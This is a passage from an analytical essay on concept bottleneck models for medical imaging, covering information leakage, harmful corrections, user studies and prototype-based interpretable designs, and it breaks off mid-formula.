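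Their remedy penalizes any difference between the score and what someone could predict from the concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the raw score toward 3 if the concept is present and toward −3 if it is absent. The three knees would then get nearly the same spur score, so f could no longer use that score to separate the grades. The penalty also gives users a clear value to enter when they correct a concept, instead of the percentiles that Koh and colleagues used.

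The penalty reduced Almudévar and colleagues' measure of irrelevant information in the scores from 28.1 to 0.0 on pictures of a robot arm, from 34.7 to 11.0 on a set of everyday photographs, and from 3.8 to 2.4 on pictures of birds. Concept accuracy hardly changed. The remaining leakage in the everyday photographs suggests the penalty works best when the images are simple and the labels describe them well.

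*Concept Flow Models* (2026) tries to limit leakage by structuring f as a tree of decisions, each of which uses only its own small set of concepts. The paper proves that, with meaningless random concepts, a tree with *m* decisions needs about *m* times as many concepts as an ordinary bottleneck to preserve the information that separates the outcomes. The tree structure makes it harder for a model to succeed by leakage alone, but it doesn't guarantee that any score means what its name suggests.

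### A defense of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model can't reliably recognize reptiles if its concepts don't include "scales". If its designers prevent all leakage, it will make avoidable mistakes, and people generally don't want to give up accuracy for interpretability. So the model needs some way to use information that the concepts lack.

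Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the additional information covers what the concepts leave out about the outcome (sufficiency), and if the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that changes when a user corrects that concept (localization). To encourage this, the designer adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the predicted outcome when all the concepts are set to their true values, so the model has to learn to make good use of corrections.

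The main experiment tested bird species identification with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabeled units and the new loss term identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and predicted the concepts almost as well as the bottleneck did. It also improved when users corrected its concept predictions.

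To test whether the hybrid model used the concepts in the same way as the independent model, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights for each species in both. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a hybrid model without the new loss term shared only 2.0 with the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call the independent model interpretable but not the hybrid one.

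The largest weights don't show everything that determines the prediction. The hybrid model's extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come mostly from the unlabeled units, each of which might have a small weight. A user looking at the top five concepts would recognize them all and still not know why the model chose one species over another.

Still, the hybrid design is better than the three-knee example in one respect, because it gives the additional information its own units. The spur score can then keep its meaning, and the user can see that something else contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga counts both cases as leakage, but many objections to leakage apply mainly to information hidden inside a named score, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

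The paper also concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing. It acknowledges that leakage can make corrections much less effective if conditions change after training, and can help a model learn shortcuts that violate fairness or privacy. Espinosa Zarlenga considers these safety concerns legitimate but doesn't try to rebut them, because shortcuts are a problem for deep networks in general. That is a reasonable way to limit a paper's scope, but a hospital has to worry about shortcuts whether or not other networks share them.

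Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that the concepts can only partially explain such a model's predictions, but replies that partial explanations are useful and that experts often give them too. Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on what it leaves out. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts capture, so the model might encode signs of spread in its score for tumor grade. A doctor who corrected the tumor grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread too. They advise developers to conclude that a concept-based model doesn't suit the task if even a complex predictor can't infer the outcome from the true concepts and no more concept labels are available.

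### Corrections that make predictions worse

Four months after the defense appeared, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed that its two conditions do not guarantee that corrections help. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

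Their proof can be illustrated with knees. Suppose a model has a spur score and one unlabeled unit, and the outcome also depends on whether there is a cyst. The unit is 0 if the spur score matches the cyst's value (1 if present, 0 if absent) and 1 if they differ. A spur score of 1 and a unit of 0 therefore indicate a cyst, and f predicts the outcome accordingly. Now suppose the knee has a cyst but no spur, and the model wrongly gives a spur score of 1. The radiologist corrects the score to 0, but the unit stays at 0, so together they now indicate no cyst. Her correction introduces an error about the cyst, and if cysts affect the outcome more than spurs, the prediction gets worse.

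Verghese and colleagues also tested how often corrections do harm. They trained bird models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the loss term from the defense, the models did slightly better once every concept was correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point rose above its level before any corrections. This matters because a busy radiologist will probably correct only one or two concepts.

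The harm was usually small. The largest increase in the loss as concepts were corrected averaged 0.0054. Verghese and colleagues reduced this to 0.0004 by adding a training penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. The share of correction orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and task accuracy stayed at about 78%. They also found that harm was more common when the concepts left out more of what determines the species, which is when the defense recommends leakage.

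The case for tolerating leakage is weakest where the concepts are nearly complete, as they are in the knee x-ray task. In Margeloiu and colleagues' test, the predictor that received the true values of all ten concepts had an error of only 0.16, so most of the knee models' error comes from predicting the concepts wrongly from the x-ray, not from missing concepts. With all ten concepts, joint training improved on independent training by just 0.02, so a hospital would lose very little accuracy by choosing the independent model.

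## The reply that a concept can be checked without being explained

Misplaced cues and leakage are good reasons not to take a concept score at face value. Supporters of bottlenecks can reply that nobody has to, because a radiologist who wants to know whether a knee has a bone spur can look at the x-ray. The argument behind this reply has four steps:

1. Every explanation stops somewhere. If the model predicts severe arthritis because of a spur, and reports a spur because of a bright edge, someone can still ask why the edge counted.
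2. An explanation can reasonably stop at a claim that the listener can verify for herself.
3. "This knee has a bone spur" is such a claim for a radiologist.
4. A model that computes its output openly from such claims therefore explains enough, even if nobody can explain how the concept predictor, g, arrived at them.

Suppose the label predictor, f, was trained on true concept labels and receives only "present" or "absent" for each concept, and the radiologist confirms every one. How the concept predictor, g, produced those values then doesn't matter for this patient. Even if g found the spur by detecting a hospital marker, the spur is there, and the grade follows from facts she has confirmed. If f receives soft scores instead, her check is incomplete, because she can confirm that there is a spur but not that 0.6 is the right score for it.

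The argument also works only if concepts are easier to judge than the outcome. Otherwise, the radiologist could check the model's grade directly, and an end-to-end network would do just as well. Koh and colleagues point to tasks that clearly meet this condition, such as identifying birds, since most people can see the color of a wing but can't name the species. The condition is less clearly met for knees, because someone who can read spurs and joint spaces can usually grade the knee too. Even then, the list of concepts shows the radiologist whether she and the model disagree about the spur or the joint space.

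"Checking" a concept can mean comparing g's scores with concept labels on a test set before anyone uses the model, or looking at the patient at hand. The evidence for these two kinds of checking is quite different.

### Relying on a good record

Doctors rely on laboratory tests and also on drugs that they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and why lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. If testing matters more than explanation for drugs and surgery, it could matter more for concept predictors too.

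Durán and Jongsma would trust medical algorithms on evidence of their reliability, a view they call computational reliabilism. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but object that having good reason to believe a result (epistemic justification) is different from being justified in acting on it (normative justification). For example, a patient who is refused a knee replacement might accept that the model is nearly always right and still be owed a reason that refers to her knee. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list among their critics' common worries that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

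Others have gone further and called a preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability against this charge. In a 2025 review of both sides of the debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A knee model that advises a radiologist would be among the less worrying systems.

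The appeal to reliability undercuts the case for bottlenecks. If a good record justifies relying on g, it also justifies relying on an end-to-end network with an equally good record of grading knees, and the bottleneck is unnecessary. The bottleneck does provide a more detailed record, since developers can test ten readings separately and might find, for example, that the model is reliable about joint space but not about sclerosis. That detail is useful, but it is much less than Rudin asked for.

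### What an average leaves out

A good record also depends on the test set. Koh and colleagues warned that a skewed validation set can hide a model's reliance on spurious cues. In one experiment, they cut birds out of their photographs and, for training, pasted each species onto its own type of background, so that all robins might appear against the sky. For testing, they shuffled the backgrounds. The bottleneck models then got about 7% of concepts wrong, compared with about 3% on the ordinary photographs. A test set with the same backgrounds as the training set would probably have hidden much of this difference.

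Even without such a shift, an average says little about a single case. For Koh and colleagues' independent and sequential bird models, the error of 3.4% means nearly four wrong concepts out of 112 for an average bird. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 112 right would be

0.966¹¹² ≈ 0.02,

so only about one bird in fifty would have a completely correct list. But the errors are not independent, as results from Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, show. The last column of the table gives what independence would imply.

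| Model | Single concepts right | All 112 right | All 112 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.4% | 36.4% | 1.6% |
| Concept embedding | 96.5% | 39.6% | 1.8% |
| Energy-based | 97.3% | 71.3% | 4.7% |

The errors cluster in certain birds, probably because a network that mistakes one species for another gets many of the species-wide labels wrong at once. With the standard model, about a third of birds have no errors, and the rest have more than six on average. With the energy-based model, fewer birds have errors, but those that do have more than ten on average.

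Clustering partly helps users, because finding one wrong concept gives them reason to doubt the others. Shorter lists are also more likely to be completely correct. With ten concepts instead of 112 and the same error rate, 71% of lists would have no errors if errors were independent. But a radiologist can't tell from test-set figures whether the model has got concepts wrong for the knee in front of her.

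### Simulated corrections

To estimate what checking individual cases could achieve, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. For knees, they fixed the order of corrections in advance, starting with the concept whose correction had most improved the grades on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but became the best once all ten concepts were corrected.

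One radiologist supplied most of the corrected values, while two supplied the grades, with a third brought in for some disagreements. Similar networks match the final grades about as well as individual radiologists do. Koh and colleagues took these facts as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but wrote that showing this would require careful studies with people.

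The simulated corrections could also look more effective than real ones would be. For participants who never reached grade 2, the labels for spurs and sclerosis were filled in as zeros, so correcting a prediction to zero gives the model information about the grade, not about what a radiologist saw.

The bird results have a similar problem. Koh and colleagues call them optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts make no mistakes and that the species-wide labels fit every bird. A simulated user who corrects the belly color supplies the species' usual color, so enough corrections practically identify the species.

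*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* corrects the most uncertain concepts first and measures the area under the accuracy curve as corrections accumulate. Its model scores 99.3 out of 100 on birds but only 51.0 on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday photographs. An energy-based model scores 86.3 on birds and 33.3 on CIFAR-100.

Starting with the most uncertain concept makes sense only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that concepts with a score of 0.7 are present about 70% of the time. The same paper measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs, and found a gap of 10.9 percentage points for the energy-based model and 1.0 for its own model. If the gap is large, a radiologist who has time to check only two concepts may check the wrong two.

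Another way to save her time is to let one correction update related concepts. In the energy-based model, correcting "yellow breast" can also correct "yellow belly". Xu and colleagues found that their model predicted concepts most accurately at every level of correction, but identified species less accurately after corrections than the standard model. They attribute this to the standard model's strict bottleneck, where even a few correct concepts can strongly affect the prediction.

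### How people use the concepts

Real users don't know the correct labels, and they may not bother to check. Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran two experiments for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, one in which 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent and one in which 342 classified birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each model had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows, and a linear label predictor.

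Each participant judged ten items without feedback. The researchers selected the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. Participants received one of four levels of support, and the table shows how often they were right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

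Someone who always copied the model would have scored 80%. People who saw only the prediction scored about the same, and people who also saw the concepts scored two or three points above 80%. In both experiments, people who saw the concepts were significantly more accurate than people with no support, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction.

The concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong. People who saw only the prediction classified 55% of these correctly, compared with 68% for people who also saw a fixed list of concepts. The second group did about as well as people with no support, so the concepts seem to have undone the harm from a wrong prediction.

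With sparrows, support helped mainly when the model was right. On the sparrows it classified correctly, people were right 74% of the time without support, 85% with the prediction, and about 90% with the concepts. On the sparrows it got wrong, people who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time, compared with about 70% for people without support, a figure inferred from the averages. That difference was not significant. Being able to check the concepts evidently does not stop people from following a mistaken model.

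One reason is that people left most of the mistakes alone. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts for emails and 33% for sparrows, compared with 9% and 5% of the correct ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest changed roughly a third of the wrong email concepts and half of the wrong sparrow concepts.

Changing a concept was associated with more accurate answers for sparrows but not for emails. People were right about 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues suggest that, with sparrows, the concepts were easier to judge and people were less confident in their own answers. Two of the researchers independently labeled the concepts in the test items and agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74%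 for emails. At that rate, two careful people would disagree about one or two of the six concepts in a typical email.

The email model also had little to gain from corrections, since checking concepts improves a prediction only if the mistakes lie in the concepts. Its accuracy on test emails was 92.3% with predicted concepts and 93% with the dataset's concept labels. For sparrows, the correct labels raised accuracy from 81% to 100%, which is not surprising because every bird of a species had the same labels.

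Leaving out the third who never changed a concept raises accuracy for sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the prediction. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect self-selection, since people who use the controls may be more motivated. They note that leaving out the same kind of people in the email experiment did not produce a comparable improvement. That only partly answers the concern, because extra effort may help more when the answer is visible in a photograph. The group that saw only the prediction presumably had unmotivated members too, but nobody could identify and exclude them.

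The sparrow experiment also gives a small example of the problem with names. The researchers renamed some concepts to make them clearer, but two of the new names describe different features. Scores trained on "brown crown" were shown as "crested head", and scores trained on "buff nape" (the back of the neck) as "warm-colored eyebrow". Someone who saw a crest and switched that concept on gave f a value it had learned to treat as a brown crown.

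The display also left out the strength of each concept's score, which f used. It showed only whether each concept was detected, so the instructions had to warn participants that the same detected concepts could lead to different predictions. Participants could check whether the throat was white, but not whether the model's score for whiteness had the right strength.

Finally, mistakes in the concepts can make people reject good predictions. Among sparrows that the model classified correctly, people who could see but not change the concepts tended to make more errors when more concepts were wrong, while people who could change them did not. The difference between the groups was significant, but neither trend was significant on its own, and no bird had more than two wrong concepts.

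### Doctors and concept explanations

These participants were not experts, and nobody's health depended on their answers. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology used a bottleneck model. Each participant decided whether ten images showed malignant melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the participants could change any of them with a slider. The model classified 88% of its test images correctly, but only seven of the ten images in the study.

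Seven of the doctors made a total of 93 changes to the concepts and were right 78.6% of the time, almost the same as the five who made none (78.0%). The changes generally made the concepts more accurate, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis, and the diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors did.

In about half of the changes, the doctors appeared to be testing how the model would respond rather than making corrections. They moved a slider to an intermediate value, or moved the same one repeatedly. This is a legitimate use of a bottleneck, and perhaps a more natural one than correction for an expert who has already made up her mind about the image.

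Furby and colleagues also suspect that doctors trusted the model too much when they changed no concepts. On those images, doctors agreed with the model's diagnosis 82% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. On images where they changed concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66% of the time. But doctors may be more likely to change concepts when they already disagree with the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern. Some images might also be hard for both doctors and the model to diagnose. As Bogani and colleagues point out, the experiment had no group without support and no group without concepts, so it can't separate these explanations.

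A second experiment split 104 laypeople playing blackjack into eight groups of 13. The concepts described the cards, and the model suggested a move. Showing the concepts raised the share of good moves from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. Letting people change the concepts did not significantly improve their play further, and fewer than half of those who could change them tried. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reading the concepts rather than editing them.

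Evidence from other clinical studies is more favorable but mostly concerns what doctors think of the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to ones that highlight influential pixels.

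The review's most informative comparison involves prostate MRI scans. Ten radiologists gave poor ratings to explanations that highlighted regions of the scan, mainly because the highlights were often in the wrong place, and a companion study found that such explanations did not improve lesion detection. Seven radiologists who used interactive concepts reported better understanding and trust and also scored lesions more accurately. The studies differed in design, and seven radiologists is a very small sample, but this is one of the rare results in which concepts improved clinicians' accuracy.

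Favorable opinions are weak evidence of better decisions. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) tested an explainable model, though not a concept bottleneck. Clinicians estimated gestational age on their own, then with the model's predictions, and then with explanations as well. The predictions reduced their errors. Adding explanations did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their reported trust, but their confidence continued to rise, possibly just because they were doing the task for the third time. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, so they may have used the explanations to decide when to doubt themselves.

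None of these studies tested a radiologist correcting the knee model. We still don't know whether a radiologist would come close to the simulated gain from two corrections.

### Concepts that are too easy or too hard to check

The reply also works only for concepts that people can identify in the image themselves, and for those the model just saves them labor. If nobody can identify a concept, nobody can check the model's prediction of it, and the explanation rests on a claim that users have to take on trust.

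Checking a bone spur takes about as much work as finding one, so a radiologist who confirms all ten concepts for every knee saves almost no time. She saves time only on the concepts she leaves unchecked, and for those she relies on the model's track record. How well this works depends on whether she checks the right concepts, and the sparrow experiment gives little reason to expect that she will.

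The number of concepts also matters, because people are unlikely to check 112 attributes for each patient. Furby and colleagues cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, and Bogani and colleagues used only six to limit the mental effort.

A model can still be useful for concepts that a person reads easily. If it predicts a spur that a radiologist overlooked, she has a reason to look again. A specific finding like this is easier to check than a bare prediction of severe arthritis, because she knows where to look.

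At the other extreme, a model might predict from a microscope image whether a tumor has a particular mutation. No pathologist can confirm this by looking at the image. A laboratory test could, but a hospital that had to test every patient wouldn't need the prediction. Users of a bottleneck built on such concepts could read its label predictor but couldn't judge whether the inputs to it were correct.

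Many medical concepts fall between these extremes, because someone can check them but not quickly, not without special training, or not with complete agreement.

| Concept | How to check it | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mild narrowing of the knee joint | Measure the gap on the x-ray | Takes time, and readers may disagree about borderline cases |
| Sclerosis of the bone | Have a radiologist grade it | One reader's grade may differ from another's |
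| Plaque or scale on the skin | Have a dermatologist look | A family doctor may be less sure |
| Volume of the left ventricle | Trace the chamber on the ultrasound | Takes time and skill |

A cardiologist can easily check a heart volume roughly, but not precisely. She would reject a volume of 2 milliliters as impossible. Even after Han and Kim trained their model on true volumes, however, its average error was about 26 milliliters. If the model's estimate were 92 milliliters for a ventricle that holds 118, she might not notice the error without tracing the chamber herself.

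The reply is strongest for these intermediate concepts, because the model saves work and the hospital can still check whether its scores are accurate. For example, specialists could read a sample of the hospital's own cases without seeing the scores, and doctors could request a careful measurement whenever a borderline value would change the treatment.

A random sample can miss a rare problem, however. If a hospital marker misleads the network in 1% of knees, a random sample of 100 knees has a 37% chance of including none of those knees. The specialists would do better to include knees with a marker but no spur, but someone would have to suspect the marker first, and a list of concept scores doesn't show that it matters.

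## The reply that the concept predictor can be made interpretable too

If the concept predictor, g, showed the evidence behind each score, people might notice it relying on a hospital marker. Several groups have therefore redesigned g so that people can follow more of it. Each design still contains a network that nobody can follow, so the strength of the reply depends on what that network does and how easily people can test it.

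### Prototypes and a mammography model

Rudin's group developed the best-known design, the prototype network, which makes predictions on the basis that "this looks like that". The original version, ProtoPNet (Chen and colleagues, 2019), identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with *prototypes*, which are stored patches from training images. It might predict a species because the bird's head looks like one stored patch and its wing looks like another.

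Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, adapted this design to mammograms. Their model first classifies the margin (the edge) of a mass in the breast as circumscribed, meaning clearly defined, indistinct, or spiculated, meaning that spikes radiate from it. Only then does it predict whether the mass is cancer. It works as follows:

1. A standard image network turns the area around the mass into a 14-by-14 grid, in which each cell holds 512 numbers.
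2. The model compares every cell with 11 prototypes, each of which belongs to one margin type. If *d* is the squared distance between a cell's numbers and a prototype's, their similarity is log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is large when *d* is close to zero and shrinks toward zero as *d* grows.
3. For each prototype, the model averages the nine highest similarities.
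4. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each margin type.
5. A weighted sum of the three margin scores gives the probability of cancer.

During training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from a real mammogram of the same margin type, so a radiologist can look at the patch it came from.

This is a concept bottleneck model with margin types as its concepts. Barnett and colleagues trained the first four steps until performance stopped improving, then fitted the last step without retraining the others. This amounts to sequential training, so the cancer labels could not change how the model scores margins, but the raw margin scores could still leak information other than margin type to the last step.

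When the researchers first applied ProtoPNet to mammograms, it was accurate on the validation images but relied on medically irrelevant regions. They had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and penalized prototypes for responding anywhere else. The table compares the resulting model with the original ProtoPNet and with a standard network explained by Grad-CAM. The last two rows show what share of the most strongly highlighted 5% of the image was in the relevant region.

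| Measure | Mammography model | ProtoPNet | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve, margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Highlighted area inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Highlighted area on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

The penalty kept the prototypes on the lesion, but more than half of the highlighted area still fell outside the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) introduced a successor model to address this problem. It notes that the earlier prototypes often covered more than the margin, or even the entire lesion, which left users to analyze the margin themselves.

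The model predicted cancer with an area under the curve of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a standard network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists' own estimates. With only 75 test images, the model's 95% confidence interval was 0.74 to 0.94, so these differences could be due to chance. The researchers had also excluded masses with obscured margins, about half of their dataset, because such margins are of little help in telling whether a mass is cancer.

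The highlighted areas are only approximate. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* that prototype networks compute similarity in a late layer, where each cell often depends on pixels outside the region the user sees. A prototype could appear to match the edge of a mass while partly responding to the tissue around it.

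A radiologist can follow the mammography model's arithmetic from the similarities to the probability of cancer, but not how the image network in step 1 determines which patches count as similar. That network is the same kind as the black box in the comparison, so the opaque part is no smaller, although it now measures resemblance instead of diagnosing cancer.

### Prototypes with named concepts

ProtoPNet's prototypes have no names, so users have to guess whether a patch stands for the color of a wing, its pattern or something else. The Prototype-Grounded Concept Models of Colamonaco and colleagues attach named concepts to each prototype:

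1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts. For photographs of faces, these are the skin, hair, lips and nose. The model blacks out everything outside each part.
2. An encoder network turns each part into a list of numbers and compares it with every prototype. The model converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1.
3. Each prototype has a probability for each concept. The model averages these probabilities according to the shares, and rounds the result to "present" or "absent".
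4. The label predictor, f, computes the outcome from the rounded concepts.

Suppose a knee model has three prototypes for the edge of a bone: a large spur, a small spur and a smooth edge. Their probabilities for "bone spur" are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.05. If their similarities to a new x-ray are 4, 2 and 1, the prototypes' shares are proportional to e⁴, e² and e¹, or about 84%, 11% and 4%. The probability of a spur is then about 0.91, which the model rounds to "present" to prevent leakage.

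The model's main aid to users is a table that shows a picture of each prototype next to its concepts. In the face model, for example, one patch of hair appears beside "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair", and anyone can check whether the picture fits. The table also defines each concept. "Brown hair" means that part of the image looks enough like at least one prototype listed as having brown hair.

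The pictures would be misleading if a prototype's numbers contained information that its picture did not show. To prevent this, the model draws a picture from the numbers, runs the picture through the encoder, and uses only the numbers that come out:

e′ = encoder(decoder(e)),

where *e* is the original list of numbers and the decoder is the network that draws the picture. Halfway through training, the model also replaces each drawn picture with the most similar real image part from the training data. Whatever the encoder uses to represent a prototype must then be somewhere in the picture, although it might be something that people would overlook.

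Colamonaco and colleagues compared their design with a standard bottleneck on pairs of colored digits, faces and birds. Concept accuracy here gives equal weight to cases where a concept is present and cases where it is absent.

| Model | Digits: concepts / task | Faces: concepts / task | Birds: concepts / task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 99.2% / 99.6% | 81.3% / 84.0% | 89.9% / 63.6% |
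| Prototype-grounded | 99.2% / 99.7% | 78.5% / 83.0% | 90.0% / 63.4% |
| End-to-end network | no concepts / 99.2% | no concepts / 84.7% | no concepts / 64.5% |

The design lost a little accuracy on faces and essentially none on digits and birds. However, the bird experiment skipped segmentation, the part of the design that matters most here. The researchers instead gave the model the output of a network they had already trained to predict species and attributes from whole photographs, so the bird prototypes depend on a network as opaque as any standard concept predictor.

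Another experiment showed how people could repair a model by correcting its list of prototypes, which a standard concept predictor doesn't have. The researchers changed 30% of the labels for threes to "one" and 30% of the labels for fours to "eight" in the training data. As a result, some prototypes had the wrong concepts, such as a picture of a four listed as an eight. Deleting the wrong prototypes after training raised concept accuracy on correctly labeled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabeling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

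A four is easy to tell from an eight. Colamonaco and colleagues published rows of their tables in which the concepts are recognizable, but they did not test whether users could find misaligned prototypes among the 120 in the face model. A radiologist's task would be harder, because she would have to decide whether a small bump in a cropped picture is a spur.

The segmentation step offers some protection against a hospital marker. If the model crops the x-ray to the edge of the bone, the encoder never receives the corner of the image where the marker appears. But the segmentation network still processes the whole x-ray, so the marker could influence where it draws the outline. A hospital could test for this by covering the marker and checking whether the outline moves.

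### Tests of learned similarity

Defining "brown hair" as "looks like one of these pictures" is useful only if the encoder's measure of similarity is close to ours. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether images that look alike to people are also similar to ProtoPNet, and whether images that are similar to ProtoPNet also look alike to people.

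To test whether patches the network treats as similar also look similar to people, they chose a prototype of a bird's head that had correctly matched the head in a new photograph. They then searched for a change to the photograph that would move the match, altering each pixel by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. In their published example, the prototype then matched the bird's stomach even more strongly, although people could not see the change and the network still identified the species correctly.

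To test the opposite case, they applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of half the species. Compressed and uncompressed versions of a photograph look nearly the same to people. But when the researchers gave the network the uncompressed version of a bird from one of the compressed species, its similarity to the prototypes fell sharply. The network had learned to use traces of compression, and the explanation didn't show this.

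The search for tiny changes is a harsh test, like the adversarial tests of locality. The compression test is more worrying for hospitals because x-rays from different machines can differ in similar ways. If one hospital's machine leaves a faint texture on its images and that hospital treats more severe cases, a prototype of a bone spur could match partly because of the texture. The radiologist would see two spurs side by side and find the match convincing. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced the problem by training on altered images, but this made the network less accurate.

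*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared networks' similarity scores with people's ratings. The correlation was only 0.06 for ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and there was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. After seeing the explanations, participants believed that 54% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions were correct. In cases where the model was right, participants had to pick the correct prediction from four explained alternatives. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM heat maps, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

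These participants were not bird experts, and the researchers hid the species names so they would have to rely on the explanations. The researchers also designed a separate display for each method, which makes the comparison with Grad-CAM less certain. A radiologist would know much more about spurs than the participants knew about birds, and might reject more of the bad matches.

Smaller studies also found problems. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people judged prototypes of everyday objects and rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the object. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared 1,156 pairs of matches and found those from all but one of the later methods less convincing than ProtoPNet's. The review *This looks like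 what?* (2025) describes the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved.

Some researchers now measure similarity automatically because human ratings are expensive. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports that its prototypes resemble new images 17% more closely than those of the best earlier method, according to two measures meant to approximate human perception. Both measures rely on neural networks, so they use one learned idea of similarity to check another. They are useful for comparing many models quickly, but a hospital would still need radiologists to judge a sample of the matches.

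None of these studies tested Prototype-Grounded Concept Models, which may do better because they learn similarity from both concept labels and image reconstruction. But concept labels would not stop their encoder from using a texture that always appeared with spurs in the training images.

### Showing where a concept is, or what changes it

Other designs keep the concept scores of a standard bottleneck but tie them to places in the image. The model in *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) computes a coarse map of scores for each concept. To produce training targets without human labels, Benou and Riklin Raviv used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They drew a red circle around one location in an image, used CLIP to score how well each concept described it, and repeated this across a grid of locations. The model learns to reproduce these scores, averages each map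 into a single concept score, and passes the averages to a linear label predictor.

A user can then raise or lower a concept in one place and see how the prediction changes. For example, a radiologist could remove the spur concept from the inner side of the joint without changing the outer side. But the maps come from the features of an ordinary image network, which Benou and Riklin Raviv themselves describe as a black box. The targets also depend on CLIP, which might be good at finding a tennis ball but much worse at finding sclerosis.

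*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a way to show what in an image affects a concept score, as well as where it is. The researchers trained one network to generate medical images from numerical settings and a second to find the settings for a given image. They computed concept scores from these settings with linear layers. To explain a score, they gradually adjusted the settings that raise or lower it, regenerated the image each time, and marked the regions that changed consistently.

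If a spur score relied on a hospital marker, the marker might appear and disappear in the redrawn x-rays, which a radiologist would notice at once. This could happen only if the generator could draw the marker and the second network had captured it. The model predicted concepts about as well as other bottlenecks, with an average F1 score of 63% on skin images and 39% on chest x-rays, where a standard bottleneck scored the same. However, the researchers judged the marked regions only by looking at examples, even though their skin images were annotated with the concepts' locations.

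### Contributions that add up exactly

A saliency map usually approximates what a network computes. B-cos networks avoid the approximation by using layers whose outputs split exactly into contributions from their inputs. Each unit in such a layer computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

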